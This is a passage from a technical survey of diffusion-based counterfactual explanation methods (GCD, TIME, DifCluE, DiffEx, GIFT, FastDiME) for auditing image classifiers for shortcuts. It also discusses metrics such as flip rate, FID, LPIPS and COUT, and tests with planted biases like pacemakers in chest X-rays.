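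The auditor can separate the effects of the attributes by editing one at a time. Suppose the average probability of "old" is 0.10 for the originals, 0.12 with glasses alone, 0.70 with wrinkles alone and 0.72 with both. The wrinkles account for nearly all of the effect. If wrinkles alone gave 0.15 and both gave 0.72, the classifier would be responding to the combination.

The same direction can also change different faces in different ways. One g-direction for age changed the skin and mouth area of a woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. A map of the average pixel change would blend these cases and show a general effect around the mouth.

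### A heat map from the same path

GCD tries to separate relevant from irrelevant changes with a variant of Integrated Gradients. For each pixel, Integrated Gradients averages the classifier's gradient along a path from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. GCD replaces the black image with a realistic one, which it creates by following the direction until the probability of the original class is close to zero. The images along the way form the path.

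Without access to gradients, GCD estimates them from differences between neighbouring images on the path. With $m$ images $\tilde x^1,\dots,\tilde x^m$, the original $x$ and the baseline $x'$, pixel $i$ gets the value

$$A_i=\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(\tilde x^{k+1})-f(\tilde x^{k})}{\tilde x_i^{k+1}-\tilde x_i^{k}}.$$

The formula divides the full change in the score by the change in one pixel, even though all the pixels change at once. Suppose the score falls by 0.25 at each of four steps. A tooth pixel changes by 0.2 per step and causes the whole fall, while a hair pixel that has no effect on the score changes by 0.01 per step. The tooth pixel's average ratio is −0.25 / 0.2 = −1.25, and multiplying by its total difference of −0.8 gives 1. The hair pixel's ratio is −0.25 / 0.01 = −25, and multiplying by its total difference of −0.04 also gives 1. Pixels that change at a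 steady rate all get the same value, whether or not they affect the score.

In real images, pixels change by different amounts, so the maps aren't uniform. In one smile example, the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose but not a hair clip that also changed. Sobieski and Biecek show that their maps are sparser than a plain difference between the two images, but a sparse map could still highlight pixels that didn't influence the classifier. Restoring the original pixels in the highlighted areas would test whether they did.

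### New words for the predicted classes

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, share a vocabulary across the dataset instead of a direction. Their method, TIME, teaches Stable Diffusion new words, each of which is a learned vector that takes the place of an ordinary word's numerical code:

1. Learn context words from all of the classifier's training images, without labels. For CelebA-HQ, they capture the fact that the images are centred portraits.
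2. Learn class words from the images that the classifier assigned to each class, whether or not it was right.
3. Invert a photograph using the words for its predicted class, and denoise it using the words for the other class.

The last step uses the exactly invertible sampler that carries two copies of the noisy image. Denoising also pushes the image away from its old class:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,C_{\text{target}})-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,C_{\text{source}}).$$

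Ordinary classifier-free guidance subtracts the unconditional prediction. Subtracting the prediction for the old class instead raised the flip rate from 75.9% to 92.9% on 1,000 images in the smile task.

In the main tests on CelebA-HQ, TIME flipped 97.1% of predictions for smiling and 89.9% for age. A face-verification network still recognised the same person in 96.6% of the smile edits, but in only 79.3% of the age edits. On street scenes, where the classifier predicts whether a car should stop or move forward, TIME flipped 81.8% of predictions and changed most of the picture. ACE flipped 99.9% of them with much smaller changes.

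TIME needs only the classifier's labels, which is convenient but limits what it can discover. Suppose two classifiers give the same label to every training X-ray, one based on the heart and the other based on the pacemaker. TIME would learn the same words for both and make the same edits at any given setting. The classifiers might respond differently to the edited X-rays, and TIME retries with stronger settings when an edit fails, but the words describe how the images with each label differ without identifying which difference the classifier uses. GCD gets more information because it uses the classifier's scores on images it has deliberately changed.

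The learned words also have no readable meaning. Someone still has to compare the images and describe what changed.

### Several routes into one class

A dermatology classifier might call a lesion malignant because of its colour, its ragged border or a surgeon's ink marks. A single direction shared across all images would blend these cues or capture only the strongest. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) looks for separate cues by using K-means to sort the semantic codes of a diffusion autoencoder into a chosen number of groups. A linear classifier then learns to distinguish the groups, and its weights for each group give one direction. Shifting an image's semantic code along that direction moves the image towards the group.

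To test the method, Jain and colleagues merged two CelebA attributes, such as blond hair and bangs, into one class and asked for two clusters. Ideally, one direction would add blond hair and the other bangs. They repeated this with four pairs and checked the results with a separate network. The edits showed the intended attribute 83% of the time, compared with 53% for DISSECT, an earlier method that has to retrain its generator whenever the number of directions changes.

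This test was easier than an audit because the researchers knew there were two groups. K-means may also separate images by pose or lighting if these vary more than the cue does. A shortcut that appears in 2% of the images may not form its own group.

DifCluE also takes its classes from the dataset's labels, not from the classifier being audited. It therefore finds varieties within a labelled class, any of which may have no effect on the classifier's output. An auditor could cluster the images by predicted class instead, but would still have to test each direction on the classifier.

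### Ranking a list of attributes

In *DifCluE* and GCD, the direction comes first and a person names it afterwards. DiffEx, a method from 2025, starts with the names. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, show a vision-language model a few images and ask it for a hierarchy of attributes. For birds, the list goes from "beak" to "beak colour" to "yellow". A text-guided diffusion editor then makes each change, and DiffEx measures its influence on the classifier:

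$$I(a)=\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C\big(g(x_i,a)\big)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}C(x_i)\right|.$$

Here $C$ is the classifier's score for the original class and $g(x_i,a)$ is image $x_i$ after an edit to attribute $a$. Trying every combination of attributes would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search. It scores the broad groups and keeps the most influential ones. It then adds more specific attributes from the next level, keeping each one only if it increases the influence.

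The search found that adding a collar makes a pet classifier more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more of the dogs in its training images wore one. For an age classifier, a Balbo beard (a moustache and a separate chin beard) had more effect than a full beard. DiffEx can miss a specific style like this if the broad attribute has little effect, because it drops the group before testing the styles in it. It can also miss attributes that matter only in combination.

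Participants shown the bird edits identified the changed attribute in 88.4% of cases, compared with 76.5% for StylEx and 53% for heat maps. This shows that people can recognise the edits, but not that the edits changed nothing else. Separate ratings were lower for isolating the attribute than for image quality (3.2 against 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces).

Choosing the strongest of many attributes also exaggerates its effect. Suppose 300 unrelated attributes have no effect, and the score change for each varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaged over 50 images, the largest of the 300 measured effects would still be about 0.09. The DiffEx algorithm does not remeasure the selected attributes on new images, so an auditor should do so.

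### From edits to sentences and back

GIFT combines class-flipping edits with attribute edits. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, start from many local edits and turn them into sentences about the whole classifier, such as "class 1 implies the presence of a red object":

1. Make class-flipping edits of many images, using the classifier's gradients.
2. Have a captioning model describe each change, for example "the red thing became purple".
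3. Give a language model all the captions and the corresponding changes in prediction, and ask it for general rules.
4. Test each rule on a validation set, by adding the named concept to images without it and removing it from images with it.
5. Combine or refine the rules and test them again.

The language model never has access to the classifier. It can invent a rule, but the fourth step should expose one that doesn't hold. Let $M_1(x)$ be the classifier's decision, 0 or 1, when image $x$ contains the concept, and $M_0(x)$ its decision when it doesn't. One of the two versions is the original and the other an edit. The Causal Concept Effect is

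$$\text{CaCE}=\frac1N\left|\sum_x\big(M_1(x)-M_0(x)\big)\right|.$$

An effect of 1 means that the concept alone controls the decision, and 0 means that it has no net effect. Suppose a classifier detects red metal objects, but the rule includes only "red object". Removing the red objects might flip the classifier's decision on 60 of 100 images, while adding a red object, often a rubber one, might flip it on 10 of another 100. The effect is 70 / 200 = 0.35. The separate rates are more informative than this average because they suggest that red is necessary but not sufficient.

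Zablocki and colleagues tested GIFT on classifiers with known rules, using CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. With a ResNet, GIFT recovered the rules for purple, cyan, rubber and metal objects, but their measured effects were 71%, 62%, 30% and 24% respectively. A correct rule can therefore get a low score. A likely reason is that a scene often contains several metal objects, and the decision changes only when the editor removes all of them. The first edits in this experiment came from a GAN-based generator, so it supports the overall procedure but provides little evidence about diffusion edits.

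To save computation, GIFT first ranks the rules by how strongly the concept correlates with the prediction, which can discard a rare shortcut. It scores each rule by the share of uncertainty about the concept that the prediction removes. Suppose 2% of X-rays show a pacemaker, a pacemaker always leads to a positive prediction, and half of all predictions are positive. The pacemaker rule scores only 0.14, although adding a pacemaker to the other X-rays would flip every negative prediction, an effect of at least 0.5. A feature present in half of the images that matches the prediction 90% of the time scores 0.53, even if the classifier ignores it.

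On driving scenes, GIFT found that a car in the left lane can lead a classifier to predict that the vehicle cannot turn right. Zablocki and colleagues revised the paper for journal publication in February 2026, and the method still relies mainly on further edits for verification. *DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), also produces written explanations of a whole classifier, but it uses synthetic images that strongly activate the classifier, so there are no real originals to compare them with.

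### Access, vocabulary and new images

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Who or what supplies the vocabulary | Test on images not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | Scores | The auditor, after looking at the edits | Yes, of the direction but not of its description |
| TIME | Predicted labels | The auditor, since the learned words are unreadable | Yes, of the edits but not of their description |
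| DifCluE | Nothing | The auditor, after looking at each cluster's edits | No test on an audited classifier |
| DiffEx | Scores | A vision-language model | No separate step |
| GIFT | Gradients for the first edits, then decisions | A captioning model and a language model | Yes, of each sentence, by further edits |

GIFT comes closest to what an auditor needs, because it tests the statement that would appear in the audit report. With GCD, the auditor can confirm that a direction flips the classifier's prediction for 96% of new faces and still be wrong that it does so by adding wrinkles. But GIFT's test depends on its image editor. If the editor also ages a face whenever it adds glasses, the statement "glasses lead to 'old'" will pass because of the aging, not the glasses.

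An auditor who has only the classifier's scores could also combine the methods by using GCD to find a change, describing it in words, and testing the description with attribute edits on new images.

### A subgroup hidden by the average

The direction for fluid around the lungs flipped the classifier's prediction on 91.1% of X-rays. Suppose an auditor gets the same rate on 1,000 scans, 80 of which come from a portable bedside machine. The direction might flip 911 of the 920 other scans, or 99%, and none of the 80. If the predicted probability falls by 0.60 on the other scans and doesn't change on the bedside scans, the average fall is 0.55. The auditor can't tell from the overall flip rate or the average fall that the direction has no effect on the bedside scans. On those scans, the classifier may rely on something the direction doesn't change, such as a marker that the machine adds, and this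 could be the shortcut the auditor is looking for.

DiffEx and GIFT average the changes in the classifier's output across images before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel out completely. If a collar raises the probability of "dog" by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its measured influence is zero. Averaging the absolute changes, as LANCE does, avoids this but needs an unedited control.

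The auditor should therefore report results separately for each scanner, hospital, age group and sex, and make sure each group is large enough. A random sample of 128 X-rays would contain only about 10 bedside scans. If the direction failed on all 10, its true flip rate in that group could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it failed on all of 80 bedside scans, the upper limit would be below 4% at the same confidence level.

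If the relevant group is unknown, the auditor can sort the images by how much the score moved and look for what the least affected ones have in common. The step size at which each image flips also helps, since GCD counts an image that flips at 0.5 the same as one that flips only at 2.8. Any group found this way needs testing on new images, because with enough possible groupings, some will look unusual by chance.

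## Measuring whether an edit worked and stayed faithful

Researchers score edits by whether the prediction changed, how close the edited image is to the original, and whether it looks real. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) groups its measures this way. An edit can score well on any one of these measures and still tell an auditor nothing, and which method performs best depends on the measure.

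### Did the prediction change?

For $N$ edited images $x_i'$ with target classes $y_i'$, the flip rate is

$$\text{FR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i')=y_i'\big].$$

In a two-class task, it counts a target probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. The mean confidence change does distinguish them, because it averages $|p(y'\mid x')-p(y'\mid x)|$, the shift in the target probability between the original and the edit. BKL looks only at the end point:

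$$\text{BKL}=1-p(y'\mid x').$$

A low BKL means that the classifier confidently assigns the edited image to the target class. BKL is a bounded remapping of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence between complete certainty in the target class and the classifier's output is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives that class. BKL remaps this to $1-e^{-(-\log p)}$, which simplifies to $1-p$.

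The number of failed edits also affects the other scores when those are computed only on successful edits. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues followed earlier work and computed FID, identity and attribute scores only on edits that had flipped the prediction. The paper on the autoencoder method DiVE gave no flip rate, and when Jeanneret and colleagues recomputed its smile edits, only 44.6% had succeeded. With 100 optimisation steps, DiVE flipped 92.0% of predictions, but its FID rose from 29.4 to 36.8, and the share of edits that still passed as the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. Including more of the difficult images may not explain all of this decline, because the longer optimisation may also have changed the easy images more.

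Averaging edit size over only the successful edits can favour a method that fails on harder images. Suppose two methods make identical edits to 45 easy photographs, with a mean pixel difference of 0.02, but only the second also flips 55 harder ones, with a mean difference of 0.06. The second method's average is 0.042, about twice the first's, even though they did equally well on the photographs both flipped. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports a similar pattern. REVISE and CEM, two optimisation-based methods that occasionally found no counterfactual, had the best scores for pixel distance, perceptual distance and FID. A fairer comparison would use only the images that every method flipped, and give each method's flip rate over all attempts.

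### How close is the edit to the original?

Besides pixel distances, researchers usually report LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the activations of an image-recognition network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\big)_{hw}\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_l$ stands for the normalised activations in layer $l$, which has $H_l\times W_l$ locations, and the weights $w_l$ come from people's judgements of similarity. Lower values mean the images look more alike.

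For faces, researchers also check whether the edit preserves identity. Face verification accuracy is the share of edits whose encoding by a face-recognition network has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of the original. Because edits at 0.51 and 0.95 both pass, Jeanneret and colleagues averaged the similarities instead in the ACE paper, calling the result face similarity. On CelebA smiles, DiME and ACE have almost the same verification accuracy (98.3% and 99.9%) but clearly different face similarity (0.729 and 0.874).

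SimSiam similarity extends this to other images by using an encoder trained without labels. To check it, Jeanneret and colleagues compared it with face similarity on CelebA-HQ smiles:

| Image pairs | Face similarity | SimSiam similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two random photographs | 0.265 | 0.434 |
| Original and DiME edit | 0.673 | 0.940 |
| Original and ACE edit | 0.894 | 0.988 |
| Original and ACE edit before inpainting | 0.920 | 0.993 |

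The two measures have been called equivalent because they rank the methods in the same order. But the SimSiam similarity scores for all the edits fall in a narrow range near 1. The gap between DiME and ACE is 0.05 on SimSiam similarity and 0.22 on the other measure, so a small difference in SimSiam similarity on street scenes or X-rays could hide a substantial change.

Another measure counts how many of CelebA's 40 attributes changed, according to a separate network that predicts them. A lower count is not always better, because if the audited classifier relies on several correlated attributes, an edit that reveals all of them will have a higher count than one that changes only the mouth. Jeanneret and colleagues proposed a different score, the correlation difference, for this reason. The attribute network may also have learned correlations of its own, so its prediction for cheekbones, for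 example, may change because the person is now smiling.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out closeness scores because an edit that spreads many small changes over the image scores well on them but tells the user nothing, whereas a readable edit moves one factor clearly. This is a fair objection to ranking edits by closeness, but the scores still have some use as a warning sign, since an edit that turns a patient's scan into somebody else's is not a valid test of the classifier.

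### Is the edit realistic?

FID compares two sets of images. A standard network, Inception, turns each image into a list of features, and FID then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\,(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big).$$

When the measure compares a set of original photographs with the set of their edits, a method that returns every photograph unchanged gets a perfect score of 0. An invisible adversarial perturbation scores close to 0 and also flips the prediction. The score therefore depends more on how much the method changed the photographs than on how real the changes look.

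The split-set FID reduces this bias by comparing the edits of one half of the dataset with the originals of the other. Jeanneret and colleagues average it over ten random splits. In their ablation, ACE's raw attacked images contained visible artefacts, and passing them through the full diffusion model without inpainting removed these. The raw images still had the better (lower) ordinary FID, at 1.87 against 2.64 for smiling and 3.93 against 4.23 for age. On the split-set FID, the two were nearly equal for smiling (4.63 and 4.61), and the cleaned images were better for age (6.20 against 6.71).

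Comparing edited photographs from one half of the dataset with originals from the other removes the advantage of comparing a photograph with its own near-copy. But a method that changes nothing would still get about the best (lowest) score possible, because unedited photographs in the two halves differ only by chance.

Augustin and colleagues closed that gap with a crossover version of FID. They divided the ImageNet classes into two sets, A and B, with similar classes in both. They edited images from A towards classes in B and vice versa, then compared the results with real training images from the target's set. Unedited photographs score badly on this test, with an average FID of 41.5. DVCE scored 17.6 and the two rival methods scored 25.6 and 27.9, so all three methods added at least some features of the target classes.

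The crossover score has a different weakness when used for an audit. Many training images of white sharks show the bars of a diving cage, so an edit that adds bars to a picture of another fish could lower the FID whether or not the audited classifier uses them.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) addresses Ho and Salimans' concern that FID may reward adversarial patterns. It replaces the networks behind FID and LPIPS with adversarially robust versions. The robust scores penalise adversarial patterns, which tend to improve the standard scores.

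### How soon does the prediction turn?

For COUT, the edited pixels replace the original ones in $K$ steps, those that changed most first. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original, $x^{(K)}$ the finished edit and $y$ the original class, then

$$\text{COUT}=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{d_k+d_{k+1}}{2},\qquad d_k=p\big(y'\mid x^{(k)}\big)-p\big(y\mid x^{(k)}\big).$$

For example, COUT might be computed for a two-class task in four steps, each of which replaces a quarter of the pixels. A compact edit raises the target probability from 0.05 to 0.65 in the first step and to 0.70 in the second. The probability then stays at 0.70 because the remaining pixels are the same in both images, giving a COUT of 0.21. A broad edit raises the probability from 0.05 through 0.15, 0.40 and 0.85 to 0.99, giving a COUT of −0.04. The broad edit scores lower, even though its final target probability is much higher, because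 it needs to change more of the picture to get there.

### Two winners on the same faces

Weng and colleagues give the fullest comparison of these scores for CelebA smiles. An arrow shows whether a higher or lower score is better. The two ACE columns differ in whether the method's distance term uses absolute or squared pixel differences.

| Measure | ACE, absolute | ACE, squared | DiME | FastDiME |
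|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate ↑ | 97.6% | 84.3% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| Mean confidence change ↑ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| BKL ↓ | 0.199 | 0.326 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Face verification ↑ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Face similarity ↑ | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.729 | 0.758 |
| Attributes changed ↓ | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.72 | 3.12 |
| FID ↓ | 1.27 | 1.90 | 3.17 | 4.18 |
| Split-set FID ↓ | 3.97 | 4.56 | 4.89 | 6.13 |
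| COUT ↑ | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.445 |

ACE with absolute differences has the best FID and COUT, but the classifier gives DiME's edits the highest average target-class probability, 0.91 compared with 0.80 for ACE's. ACE and DiME have almost the same flip rate, so ACE would look better overall if we measured only flip rate, FID and COUT.

Weng and colleagues attribute the difference in COUT to the methods' goals. ACE only needs to cross the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME explicitly maximises the target probability. Stopping early helps COUT indirectly, because an edit that stops sooner has usually altered fewer pixels, and ACE's inpainting then restores most of the rest. It doesn't raise COUT by itself, since the same sequence of changes scores lower if it ends at a lower probability. DiME continues editing after the classifier's decision flips, which strengthens the smile and gives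 the generator more opportunity to alter the rest of the face.

ACE's scores also seem inconsistent with each other. In a two-class task, $d_k$ is twice the target probability, minus 1. If the finished edits average a target probability of 0.80, their average COUT can't exceed about 0.60 unless the classifier assigns the half-finished composites a higher target probability than the finished edits. Yet ACE's COUT is 0.783. Weng and colleagues computed the flip rates, confidence changes and BKL but copied the other scores for ACE and DiME from the ACE paper, so the columns may mix different runs. ACE's flip rate was 99.9% in its own paper and 97.6% in theirs. The direction of the comparison is plausible, but the exact gap in COUT deserves little weight.

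Which edit an auditor should prefer depends on the task. An edit that barely crosses the decision boundary leaves fewer changes to inspect. One that goes well past it exaggerates the changes, making them easier to see, but also exaggerates side effects that weren't needed to change the classifier's prediction.

Weak edits are also harder to test for adversarial patterns. *Looking in the mirror* blurs each finished edit slightly and measures the flip rate again, treating a large drop as a sign of such patterns. This test is sensible and takes little compute, but blur may also push an edit with a target probability of 0.55 back over the boundary when it contains no adversarial pattern, and it will undo a real change in fine texture.

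### Asking other classifiers

Väth and colleagues (2023) argue that most assessments rely on hand-picked examples and small user studies. For systematic evaluation, they recommend computing four scores over all attempts, including failures: flip rate, LPIPS, FID and oracle target accuracy. Oracle target accuracy is the share of edits that other classifiers, trained on the same data, also assign to the target class. If only the audited classifier changes its prediction, the edit is probably adversarial.

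The experiment used DVCE to edit 300 ImageNet photographs from six classes toward each of eleven target classes. It repeated this for seven classifiers, with and without the cone projection, and with the gradient taken at either the denoised estimate or the noisy image, for a total of 92,400 edits.

The scores can diverge widely, as they do for the Swin Transformer on closely related classes such as cheetah and leopard. These FIDs use a smaller set of features, so they aren't comparable with those for CelebA.

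| Edits for the Swin Transformer | With cone projection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 90% | 71% |
| Accepted by four other trained classifiers | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Without the robust helper, the edits became mostly adversarial, yet both closeness and FID improved. Reporting only those two metrics would have made the worse edits look better. Results also depend on the choice of classes. When Väth and colleagues used the other ten targets for each source class, many of them far-fetched, the flip rate with cone projection fell from 90% to 55%.

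They also ran the method on a network with random weights. That network assigned none of the resulting edits to the target class, but the trained classifiers assigned 14 to 23% of them to it. Without the cone projection, the figure was at most 4%, so the features had come from the robust helper. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every edit that the audited classifier doesn't accept. This would remove the random network's edits, but a trained classifier accepts most of its edits, and the helper's features would remain in those. The random network is more useful as a control, because it shows what the method adds when the network has learned nothing.

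However, agreement between classifiers is a poor guide to shortcuts. An edit that removes only a pacemaker can expose a classifier's reliance on the device. Its oracle score will be low if the other classifiers don't share that reliance, but high if they all learned the same shortcut from the same training images. Väth and colleagues allow for the first case, saying that low scores needn't count against the method because the audited classifier may rely on features that aren't essential to the class.

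*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* goes further and discards flips that an independently trained classifier doesn't reproduce. This is a reasonable way to remove adversarial edits, but in an audit it would be safer to examine these flips separately, because some may show a shortcut that only the audited classifier has learned.

### Asking people

In DVCE's user study, 20 researchers from machine learning and related fields saw each original photograph with three edits of it in random order. One edit came from DVCE, one from SVCE, which optimises the pixels within a fixed distance of the original, and one from Blended Diffusion, an editing method adapted for the purpose. All three methods explained the same robust classifier. Participants chose the edits that had meaningful features of the target class, looked realistic, or made subtle but understandable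 changes, and they could choose several or none. The first three rows of the table come from the separate crossover evaluation.

| Measure | DVCE | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean target probability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
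| Judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, but participants rated the highest share of its images as realistic. They could call an image realistic whether or not it showed the target class, while the crossover FID compares the edited images with real images of the target classes. In one case, Blended Diffusion was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla but left the photograph unchanged. 80% of participants found the result realistic, and 20% found it meaningful.

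People judged only about a third of DVCE's edits realistic, a worse result than its FID suggests. They were also good at noticing whether a picture shows recognisable features of the intended class, which no automatic score in the table isolates. But a participant who sees a gorilla's face can't tell whether the face affected the classifier's prediction. Neither can the vision-language models that *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* uses in place of human judges.

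### Comparing methods at several strengths

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how to evaluate counterfactual edits much less than how to evaluate heat maps. Nearly all the comparisons described here come from papers that introduce one of the methods being compared, and these papers often copy some scores from earlier papers.

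*Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, also introduces a method, but its evaluation protocol is a clear improvement. It argues that FID and LPIPS are best at intermediate values, since no difference means no edit and a huge difference means a ruined image. Any method can also trade COUT against closeness by changing the edit strength, so comparing methods at a single setting each is unfair. The paper therefore runs ACE, DiME, two other methods and its own at a range of strengths and plots COUT against FID. At equal FID, the method with the higher COUT is better.

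ACE's lead over DiME in the CelebA table might shrink or grow on such a plot, because the table compares them at different FIDs. The plot uses FID between originals and edits, so it measures how much a method changed the images and does not test their realism. An adversarial perturbation that flips the prediction at a low FID could still score well, so an auditor would also need to check for adversarial edits.

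### Identical scores for different cues

Suppose one classifier detects an enlarged heart from its outline and another relies on the pacemaker. An edit shrinks the heart and removes the pacemaker, and the probability of disease falls from 0.90 to 0.10 in both classifiers. Flip rate, confidence change and BKL are then the same for both, as are LPIPS and FID, which depend only on the images. COUT could differ because it inserts the most changed pixels first. Those are probably the bright pacemaker's, so the second classifier's prediction would flip sooner. But a high COUT doesn't identify the pixels responsible, and the first classifier would also get one if the heart's outline had changed most.

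*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* assumes an encoder for each test dataset, which reduces each image to two interpretable factors, such as blondness and maleness for faces, or tumour probability and staining intensity for tissue slides. A researcher can then measure which factor an edit changed.

Even when an edit changes a single factor, these measures show only that the classifier can respond to that factor, not whether it usually relies on it. For example, a classifier that normally relies on the pacemaker may also change its prediction when an edit shrinks the heart far enough, and every score would count that edit as a success. To test which feature the classifier usually relies on, researchers need a classifier whose cue they planted themselves, or an edit that changes only the suspected cue on many ordinary images.

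## Switching a suspected shortcut on and off

In the final version of their FastDiME paper, presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, Weng and colleagues tested attribute edits on classifiers with planted shortcuts. An auditor who suspects that a classifier looks for pacemakers instead of enlarged hearts would use their test as follows:

1. Collect X-rays with and without pacemakers, and train a separate guiding classifier to recognise the device.
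2. Edit every test image with FastDiME, using the guiding classifier's gradient to remove the pacemaker if there is one and to add one if there isn't.
3. Give the audited classifier the original and the edited image, and record its probability of an enlarged heart for each.
4. Average the changes, keeping removals and additions separate.

In the paper's opening example, editing the pacemaker out of one X-ray lowers the classifier's predicted probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.19. The test compares the predictions before and after the edit, so it needs only the classifier's probabilities and not a diagnosis for each image. A hospital could therefore run it on its own undiagnosed scans.

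Weng and colleagues average the changes in two ways. If $f(x_i)$ is the audited classifier's probability for an original image and $f(x_i^c)$ its probability for the edited one, the absolute and the signed change are

$$\text{MAD}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(x_i)-f(x_i^c)\big|,\qquad \text{MD}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^c)\big).$$

A positive signed change means the edit lowered the probability. If a classifier treats pacemakers as evidence of disease, removing a pacemaker should produce a positive change and adding one should produce a negative change.

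### Classifiers with a known bias

Weng and colleagues built three training sets for each of four shortcuts to check that the test measures reliance on a shortcut. In the fully biased set for pacemakers, every patient with an enlarged heart has a pacemaker and no other patient does. In the next set, 75% of patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, and 25% of those without one do. In the balanced set, the share is 50% in both groups, so a pacemaker does not help predict the diagnosis. The other three pairs of shortcut and label are chest drains and collapsed lungs, ruler marks and malignant skin lesions, and smiles and age.

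They trained a ResNet-18 on each set and tested it on new images with the same bias as its training set ("matched") and on a balanced test set. The edits start from images in the balanced test set. The pacemaker experiment used 1,395 training images and 388 balanced test images.

| Shortcut and label | Positive cases with the shortcut | AUROC, matched | AUROC, balanced | Absolute change | Signed change, removal | Signed change, addition |
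|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
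| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Smile, age | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The fully biased pacemaker classifier performs very well on matched data but barely better than chance on balanced data. This fall in AUROC confirms that the classifier learned the planted shortcut, and in all four pairs the absolute change grows with the bias. Weng and colleagues found the same trend with two other networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of one or two hundredths mean little.

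### The change that remains without a shortcut

After balanced training, the absolute change is still 0.12 for pacemakers and 0.14 for smiles, although neither feature helped to predict the label in training. An auditor who measured 0.12 on an unknown classifier could not conclude from this alone that it relies on pacemakers. The values also aren't comparable between shortcuts, as the balanced smile classifier has a higher absolute change (0.14) than the fully biased chest-drain classifier (0.13).

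Part of this floor probably comes from the generator, which changes small details throughout the edited area and so slightly shifts any classifier's output. The absolute change adds up these shifts regardless of direction, whereas increases and decreases cancel in the signed change. For the balanced pacemaker classifier they cancel almost completely, leaving signed changes of −0.01 and −0.02.

The signed change therefore shows a partial bias much more clearly than the absolute change does. Between the balanced classifier and the one trained at 75%, the absolute change rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, while the signed change for removals rises from −0.01 to 0.14.

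However, a signed change can also be misleading if the editing itself pushes the probability in one direction. The balanced smile classifier shows this. Removing a smile lowers its score by 0.09, and adding one lowers it too, by 0.04. A classifier that relied on smiles should respond in opposite directions, so most of this shift must come from something that both edits have in common. If the shared effect is equally large for removals and additions, half the difference between the two signed changes cancels it:

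$$\tfrac12\big(\text{MD}_{\text{removal}}-\text{MD}_{\text{addition}}\big).$$

This figure follows from Weng and colleagues' table, although they don't compute it. For the balanced classifiers it is 0.005 for pacemakers and chest drains, −0.005 for rulers and 0.025 for smiles. At 75% it ranges from 0.05 to 0.11, and with full bias from 0.13 to 0.33. It separates the three levels of bias in every pair, and for the balanced classifiers it is much closer to zero than the absolute change is.

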